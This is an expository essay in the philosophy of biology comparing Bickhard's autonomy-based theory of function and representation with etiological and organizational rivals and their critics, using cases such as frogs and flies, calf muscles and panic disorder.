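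A rock is cohesive, but the magma that formed it cooled long ago and nothing in the rock now works to hold it together. Splitting it produces two smaller rocks. A cell uses energy to get more energy and to repair itself, and splitting it at an arbitrary point usually makes it collapse into its chemical constituents. The squeal of feedback in a public address system also helps to sustain itself, but the amplifier does almost all the work required.

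Christensen and Bickhard also count cities and species as autonomous, and they hold that reproduction makes a species cohesive. A trait could then be functional for a deer but dysfunctional for its species.

To show how the parts of such a system depend on one another, they suppose that it consists of just three processes, A, B and C. Each needs something from the other two, but will tolerate some variation in what it gets. If A<sub>v</sub>, B<sub>v</sub> and C<sub>v</sub> are the tolerable ranges, then:

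- A operates only if B is within B<sub>v</sub> and C is within C<sub>v</sub>.
- B operates only if A is within A<sub>v</sub> and C is within C<sub>v</sub>.
- C operates only if A is within A<sub>v</sub> and B is within B<sub>v</sub>.

All three also require certain environmental conditions, E<sub>1</sub> to E<sub>n</sub>, each with a range of its own.

These conditions cover only what each process needs from the others. Three processes could need one another in this way and still run down together. The system sustains itself only if, as long as everything is within range, each process also does enough to keep the other two within range. Christensen and Bickhard include this requirement by assuming from the start that the system is autonomous.

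In an animal, A could be the beating of the heart, B the metabolism of the cells, and C movement, including breathing, eating and excreting. The heart moves the blood that brings nutrients to the cells and takes their waste away. If it stops, metabolism stops, and without metabolism the heart muscle cannot beat. Metabolism also powers breathing and eating, which bring in the oxygen and food that metabolism uses. In a real animal, the tolerable range for each process depends on what the others are doing. For example, a heart rate that is ample for someone lying in bed would be too low for the same person running upstairs.

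Christensen and Bickhard use the scheme to judge how serious a failure is by asking which other processes depend on the one that failed. Heart failure kills because every other process in the body depends on metabolism and metabolism depends on the heart. Mild short-sightedness directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement. A short-sighted monkey may find less fruit and misread its companions' intentions, or it may manage well enough by listening harder and watching how the others react to predators.

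Christensen and Bickhard's account also allows for parts that help in ways they are not specialized for. Moving the legs helps blood circulate, which is why passengers who sit still through a long flight sometimes develop clots. They think it is hard to determine on an etiological account whether pumping blood is a function of the calf muscles. Their own account avoids this difficulty because a part can contribute to several processes at once, as the calf muscles do to walking and circulation.

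They take the basic kind of dysfunction to be an unmet requirement. When a heart stops, the fundamental problem is that the cells no longer get the transport they need, and the heart's failure to do its own job is secondary. They leave aside what it is for a part to have a function, though they think evolutionary history has some role in the answer. They refer readers to Bickhard's 2000 paper for the idea of functional presupposition.

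Combined with Bickhard's account of having a function, this scheme has the odd consequence that a stopped heart keeps its function for a while and then loses it. For some minutes, cells are still alive and need blood, so the heart has a function and is failing at it. Once nothing in the body is serving any function, nothing presupposes the heart, so it has no function to fail at. A pathologist who says that the heart in a corpse failed must therefore be describing the past. Christensen and Bickhard would probably not object, since they quote Aristotle's remark that a hand separated from the body is not a true hand and say that it has some genuine force on their account.

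### Is the definition circular?

Christensen and Bickhard explain norms in terms of what contributes to autonomy, and autonomy in terms of processes through which a system generates itself. If "generating itself" already means doing well at staying in existence, their explanation is circular. The early cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow ran into a similar problem in 1943, when they tried to explain purpose by negative feedback, in which a system corrects its own deviations. A deviation can only be defined relative to a goal, so their explanation assumed a goal from the start.

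Christensen and Bickhard reply that autonomy consists of two physical conditions, work and cohesion, and that either can occur without the other. A rock stays cohesive without doing any work. Many processes, such as a river turning a mill wheel, do work that adds nothing to their own cohesion. A system is autonomous when its work helps to maintain its cohesion, and one can then evaluate the work by its effect on that cohesion.

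This is a good reply to the charge of circularity because a physicist could establish whether a system does work, and whether it holds together, without knowing what is good for it. The cyberneticists had no such independent description of a goal. The independence of the two conditions is not quite what makes the reply succeed, since two normative conditions, such as honesty and courage, can also occur separately.

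The reply leaves open why cohesion should be the standard. Ranking the processes in a cell by how much heat they give off would also avoid circularity. Christensen and Bickhard can answer that the processes stop without cohesion but don't depend on anyone's interest in heat. This is a reason to choose cohesion and to accept their move from facts to norms, but someone who doubts that facts can ground norms could accept everything they say about cells and still decline to call it normative.

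### Being wrong about a fly

Representation requires only a short further step. A bacterium has no choice about what to do, since heading up a gradient triggers swimming. According to Bickhard, it will swim up a gradient of saccharin as readily as one of sugar. Saccharin does not feed it, so the functional presupposition of its swimming is false. Bickhard considers this a very primitive form of being wrong about the world.

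A frog has more options. It might be able to eat by flicking its tongue to the left or to the right, and if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it will probably do better to jump into the water. To choose, the frog needs some indication of which actions are currently possible and how they would turn out. Bickhard identifies representation with these indications. An indication that flicking the tongue to the left will lead to eating is true if such an interaction is possible, and its content is whatever must hold in the surroundings for the flick to succeed. The frog's eyes have to respond differently when a fly is there, but the frog doesn't have to represent the fly. Bickhard calls this differing response "contact" with the environment and distinguishes it from content.

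If the thing to the left is a pebble, the frog flicks its tongue but doesn't get to eat. The indication was false, and the frog can detect this because what happened differs from what it anticipated. Bickhard contrasts this with theories on which a representation is a correspondence with the thing represented. On those theories, a representation exists only when the correspondence does, and it is then correct, so it seems that no representation could be false. He grants that the philosopher Ruth Millikan's etiological theory avoids this problem. But he thinks no correspondence theory can explain how an animal could discover its own mistakes, because the animal would need some other access to the thing to compare it with the representation. *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* (2000) points out that a system that can't detect its own errors can't learn from them.

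Anticipation makes the comparison much easier, since the frog need only register whether the expected outcome occurred. Bickhard accepts that such detection is fallible. The frog might, for instance, swallow the pebble and take it for a meal. A failed attempt can show the frog only that eating was not possible there, not that the thing was a pebble.

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation* (2001), Bickhard says that a computer program gets its function from the people who design or use it. He also says that representation can arise only in embodied systems, in a way that the purely sequential formalism of Turing machines cannot capture. This does not exclude machines in principle, since he wrote in 1998 that complex artificial systems might "perhaps" have a choice among interactions. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), he complained that nobody could build a machine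 with genuine representation while understanding so little about what representation is.

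## Rival accounts of function and the objections to Bickhard's

The etiological account is the mainstream theory of function in the philosophy of biology, and the one Bickhard most wants to replace. It is based on the idea that a heart might get its function from the natural selection that shaped it, somewhat as a computer program gets its function from the people who design it.

### Functions from the past

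Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, traces the account to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts, for instance, are there because they pump blood. Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with the case of a laboratory hose that leaks a noxious gas. Any scientist who tries to seal the leak passes out, so the leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, yet nobody would call that its function.

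In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander independently repaired Wright's proposal by adding natural selection. On their account, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of its kind. Hearts like ours exist today because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than animals whose hearts pumped badly. Leaks in hoses have no such history of selection, so on this account they have no function.

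The etiological account distinguishes functions from accidental benefits. Noses hold up glasses, and the sound of a heartbeat can help a doctor diagnose a patient, but neither effect explains why people have noses or hearts. The account also explains malfunction. A heart deformed from birth may never pump properly, but it is still supposed to pump because it descends from hearts that spread by pumping. The heart's history sets this standard, so no present defect can remove it. Bickhard bases the standard on the living body instead, so he has to say that a heart loses its function soon after it stops.

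### Two lions and the first kidney

Bickhard asks us to imagine a lion that comes together by chance and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in a zoo. Both hearts pump blood. On the etiological account, only the zoo lion's heart has a function, because the other lion has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this consequence. Christensen and Bickhard conclude that etiological functions are epiphenomenal, since having one makes no difference to what the heart does. They accept that causes in the distant past can explain a heart, but deny that its having a function could consist in those causes.

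An etiologist can reply that many legitimate properties depend on history. Two patches of red skin may be exactly alike although only one is sunburn, because only one was caused by the sun. Garson also distrusts intuitions about creatures that no biologist has encountered. These replies are fair if "function" is a term for classifying organs. They are harder to accept for anyone who also explains representation by function, as both Millikan and Bickhard do, because if function depends on history, a person who came together by chance would have no beliefs, however sensibly they talked.

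The first kidney is a real case of the same problem. On the etiological account it had no function, even if its owner would have died without it, because it had no ancestors that selection had favoured for filtering blood. The etiologist can say that it did something helpful that it was not yet supposed to do. Bickhard says something similar when he allows that a thing can serve a function it doesn't have. They disagree about whether helping is already a kind of success.

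Christensen and Bickhard argue that selection presupposes norms and so can't be their source. Selection can favour a mutation only if the mutation is useful to the organism, and "useful" is a normative word. This argument seems too quick, because selection requires only that one variant leave more copies than another, and a biologist can count copies without judging anything useful. Millikan adds that almost anything could be useful in some circumstances, so only the record of past selection gives the word a definite meaning. Christensen and Bickhard have a good reply to Millikan: if usefulness had no stable patterns, selection would have had nothing to act on.

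### Short sight and calf muscles

They next complain that the etiological account treats mild short-sightedness and total heart failure as equal failures. In each case, a part doesn't do what selection favoured it for, and the account doesn't distinguish them further. An etiologist might point out that selection for working hearts has been much stronger than selection for sharp eyes. Christensen and Bickhard reply that the strength of selection isn't part of the definition, and that it would in any case concern the animal's ancestors rather than how the animal manages now. They suggest using the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson's idea of a "niche" instead, meaning the range of conditions in which a species can persist. An illness narrows the range of conditions in which an animal can live.

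I think the etiologist should concede the point about severity. A definition of function doesn't need to specify how severe a dysfunction is, just as a definition of debt doesn't need to identify which debts will bankrupt someone. Christensen and Bickhard have shown that physiology needs more than a theory of selected functions, but few etiologists would deny that.

The calf muscles help blood circulate, an example meant to show that an organ can do something important without having been shaped for it. Millikan can handle such cases, because she also counts an effect as a proper function if selection favoured some other part for making use of it. This works fairly well for calves, because the leg veins contain one-way valves, so each squeeze of the muscle pushes blood towards the heart.

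Christensen and Bickhard answer that Millikan's method fails when the part that uses the effect itself has many uses, and they have better examples than the calf. Testosterone switches on different genes in different tissues, and if one of these effects disappeared, the body would probably still make about as much testosterone. Acetylcholine makes skeletal muscle contract but slows the heart. It is hard to believe that every such effect has its own history of selection.

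Christensen and Bickhard still expect the history of selection to help explain why organisms have the parts they have, and even what it is for a part to *have* a function. When food was scarce, finches in the Galápagos evolved longer beaks that reach into small crevices, so "why is it there?" and "what does it do?" have the same answer for the beak. The two questions have different answers for old parts with many uses. Christensen and Bickhard object only to making the history of selection the source of biological norms.

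### Does a flame have functions?

The most developed alternative in Bickhard's own spirit comes from Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. They say that their central idea is the same as Christensen and Bickhard's, but that the earlier paper lacked an explicit definition. Theirs says that a trait has a function in a self-maintaining system if and only if:

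1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization;
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that each contribute to its maintenance in a different way.

A heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body going, the body builds and repairs it, and the body makes many other organs that do other jobs. Oxygen meets only the first and third, since an animal needs it but doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful but not functional. Bickhard's definition of serving a function has nothing like the second condition. Read literally, it implies that the oxygen around a candle serves a function for the flame, and that a dialysis machine serves one for a patient. Bickhard would accept this about the machine, whereas Mossio and colleagues would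 presumably call it only useful.

The third condition excludes flames. According to Mossio and colleagues, a flame's many chemical ingredients all converge on a single pattern, so one can't distinguish what each contributes. They illustrate the boundary with a molecule that only catalyses the production of copies of itself, which has no function. If some of the copies began to make a different molecule, which formed a membrane that kept raw materials concentrated inside, both the catalyst and the membrane would have functions.

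The two camps also disagree about Bénard cells, the rolling regions of fluid in a heated pan. Bickhard denies that they maintain themselves, because they do nothing to keep the burner going. Mossio and colleagues count them as self-maintaining because the cell a molecule belongs to determines which way it turns, and the turning of the molecules makes up the cell. This argument assumes that the whole acts on its own parts. Mossio and Moreno gave up that idea in their 2013 paper with Bich, so they would have to restate the argument. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because Mossio and colleagues say that self-maintenance is always relative to a context, and a flame also depends on a candle it didn't make.

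The verdict on flames is harder to defend. Other philosophers have objected to a later version of the theory, which defines functions by "constraints", things that channel a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does in a reaction. The critics argue that how many constraints a system has depends on how finely an investigator describes it, and that a candle flame passes the test when described more closely. Bickhard's own account of the flame already includes heat that melts wax and a current of air that brings in oxygen, which look like different contributions. The objection is serious for people who want flames to have no functions, but it does not count against Bickhard, who accepts that a flame's convection can serve a function.

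Bickhard has more trouble with lucky benefits. Suppose a tumour happens to press on a leaking artery and keeps the person from bleeding to death. On his account, the tumour serves a function, which is odd but tolerable. But the person's metabolism now depends on something in that place pressing on the artery, and that seems to meet Bickhard's condition for *having* a function. He could require the dependence to be part of the body's normal development, but he would then have to explain "normal", which an etiologist can already do. Mossio and colleagues are more permissive. They allow that supporting glasses may be a secondary function of the nose, and they don't think it matters how often a contribution occurs.

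### Panic attacks and squealing amplifiers

Garson objects that all such theories are too liberal. He names Christensen and Bickhard, Mossio and colleagues, and several others among his targets, and says that the problem affects every version equally. Besides the leaky hose, he takes from Boorse the example of obesity, which leads to a sedentary life, which in turn maintains the obesity, though nobody thinks that obesity has the function of making people sedentary.

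Organizational theorists have tried to exclude such cases by requiring the system to be complex or differentiated. Garson's own counterexample, panic disorder, is meant to satisfy these requirements. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture, takes it for the start of a heart attack, and panics. Afterwards the person watches for odd sensations and so notices more of them. The person also avoids the posture and so never learns that it was harmless. The vigilance, the false beliefs and the attacks each help sustain the disorder in a different way. By the organizational theorists' standards they should have functions, but psychiatrists describe them as dysfunctions.

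One could reply that only contributions to the whole organism count. Garson answers that this would abandon the generality that organizational theorists want, since some of them ascribe functions to the parts of ecosystems. Rider, in *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, defends the constraint-based version by arguing that it is a deliberately general model and that Garson misunderstands the purpose of its abstractions. Rider may be right about theory-building in biology, but that leaves open whether panic has functions.

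Garson doesn't discuss autonomy, which gives Bickhard some answers. A hole in a hose is not a far-from-equilibrium system. It needs no upkeep and would remain if every scientist left the building. Panic disorder is more like the squeal of a public address system. The amplifier does nearly all the work of sustaining the squeal, and the patient's brain and body do the same for the disorder, so the disorder is not an autonomous system.

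That reply is better than the literature on liberality would lead one to expect, but it raises a problem for Bickhard. Christensen and Bickhard count cities as autonomous, even though a city's inhabitants do nearly all of its work. If cities qualify, it's not obvious why panic doesn't. Bickhard could also accept that panic qualifies and say that vigilance is functional for the disorder and dysfunctional for the patient, as he does with a parasite and its host. Garson considers a similar reply and agrees that parts of tumours have functions, but he thinks they have them because cancer cells compete and undergo selection, which panic attacks do not.

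### Organs that do nothing for their owner

Ovaries don't keep an animal alive, and a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Such cases are a problem for theories that base function on self-maintenance, but not for etiological theories, because selection works through reproduction. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function for the individual, and suggest that they have one for a larger system that maintains itself by replacing its members. In 2009 they admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Garson prefers to describe organizational theories as having two clauses, one for parts that help themselves persist and another for parts that help their kind multiply.

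Christensen and Bickhard's claim that species are autonomous would give ovaries a function, because reproduction holds a species together. But they also measure a failure by what else depends on the part that failed, and combining the two gives strange results. Hardly anything in a species of ten million deer depends on one doe's ovaries, so her infertility would barely count as a failure. It is also unclear what holds together a species of bacteria that reproduce by dividing and never mate.

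Taking the lineage as the system brings organizational theories closer to their etiological rival, because they then explain this bee's stinger by what stingers did for earlier bees. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez, whom Garson cites, argued in 2016 that the organizational account is itself etiological. They seem to have a point, at least about reproductive organs.

### Failing by degrees

For Mossio and colleagues, a dysfunctional trait meets the second and third conditions but not the first. But a trait that fails the first condition should have no function, and so could not be dysfunctional. They avoid this contradiction by assigning functions to *types* of trait in a class of systems, so that a stopped heart belongs to a type that pumps. This requires an explanation of why a stopped heart belongs to that type even though it doesn't pump.

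Blindness is a harder test. Mossio and colleagues say that a person whose eyes fail can shift to a different "regime of self-maintenance" and find food or move about in other ways. But someone blind from birth may never have depended on sight. If functions depend on what the rest of the body currently needs, it is unclear why this person's eyes count as having failed. Bickhard could point to visual areas of the brain that would ordinarily develop with input from the eyes. An etiologist can explain the failure just by citing what eyes did for the person's ancestors.

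Organizational theories are better placed to explain degrees of failure. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2014), Xabier Barandiaran and Egbert modelled a simple metabolism whose state depends on the concentrations of food and of catalysts that help make one another. In some states it can continue indefinitely, while in others it is running down but can still recover if it gets more food. For each state, they calculated the smallest constant increase in food that would bring the system back to safety, and they drew the results as a field of arrows, with longer arrows for worse states. The system can therefore be doing badly without being dead, and its history isn't needed to measure how badly. Barandiaran (2025) has since turned to viability theory, which concerns the states from which a system can keep going, to explain malfunction itself.

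This improves on treating death as the only failure, and it fits Christensen and Bickhard's tolerable ranges well. By itself, though, the field of arrows describes only the condition of the whole system. A starving bacterium can be in a very bad state even when every part is working perfectly, so a theory of malfunction must also identify which part, if any, is at fault.

### Why should it persist?

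All these theories take persistence as the standard. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, asks what justifies this. Organizational theorists typically argue that a system must behave in certain ways because "otherwise the system would cease to exist." Corti replies that this is only a statement about causes. If nobody adds wood, the campfire will go out, but it doesn't follow that the fire ought to burn. Corti is criticizing the group around Moreno and Mossio, and mentions Christensen and Bickhard only in passing, as having a different framework based on cohesion, but the objection applies to them too.

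In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) asks for whose benefit the system persists. He too is writing mainly about Moreno and Mossio, and cites Christensen and Bickhard as an influence on them. He argues that a process has a purpose only if it is good for someone or something. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation, so being necessary for an effect doesn't make the effect a function. A network of processes that support one another is not yet an individual that could benefit from them. He also thinks self-organizing systems tend to use up whatever drives them as fast as they can. That principle is disputed, though a flame does consume the wax it depends on.

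He prefers Terrence Deacon's hypothetical "autogen", a set of molecules that catalyse one another's production and also make a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell keeps the catalysts together and stops the reaction before it exhausts its materials. If the shell breaks where more materials are available, the reaction starts again and builds another. Deacon's system has a clearer boundary than a flame and limits its own consumption, but someone who doubts that a flame ought to burn could also doubt that a shell ought to re-form.

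Whether a system is functioning well can depend on the standard used to judge it, as an experiment by Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues illustrates. They put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage. The beads join into a branching tree that repairs itself when damaged and moves around collecting charge, as if foraging. One could judge its movements by whether they preserve the tree. But the movements also tend towards states that produce entropy faster, and the tree's survival may be a side effect of that. Nothing about the system itself determines whether to judge the movements by how well they preserve the tree or by how well they dissipate energy.

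Bickhard's bacterium at least responds to differences between better and worse directions while it swims. But it detects only a stand-in for what is good for it, so saccharin can mislead it. It also remains an open question why nourishment should be the standard.

Bickhard again answers with the asymmetry between systems near equilibrium and systems far from it. A rock doesn't need any process to maintain it, so no process can fail to do so, but a cell will fall apart unless certain processes continue. The beneficiary is the system whose persistence depends on those processes.

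This explains why cells, unlike rocks, can have needs. It doesn't explain why a need should be met, and Bickhard doesn't claim it does, since he denies that stability is good in itself. Corti suggests that organizational theorists might do better to stipulate the link between organization and norms than to deduce it. Bickhard's proposal that whatever helps a system persist has succeeded *for that system* can be read as such a stipulation. That reading makes Corti's objection much weaker, but the bead tree is still a problem for Bickhard, because a physicist could stipulate a different standard for the same system and describe its behaviour at least as well.
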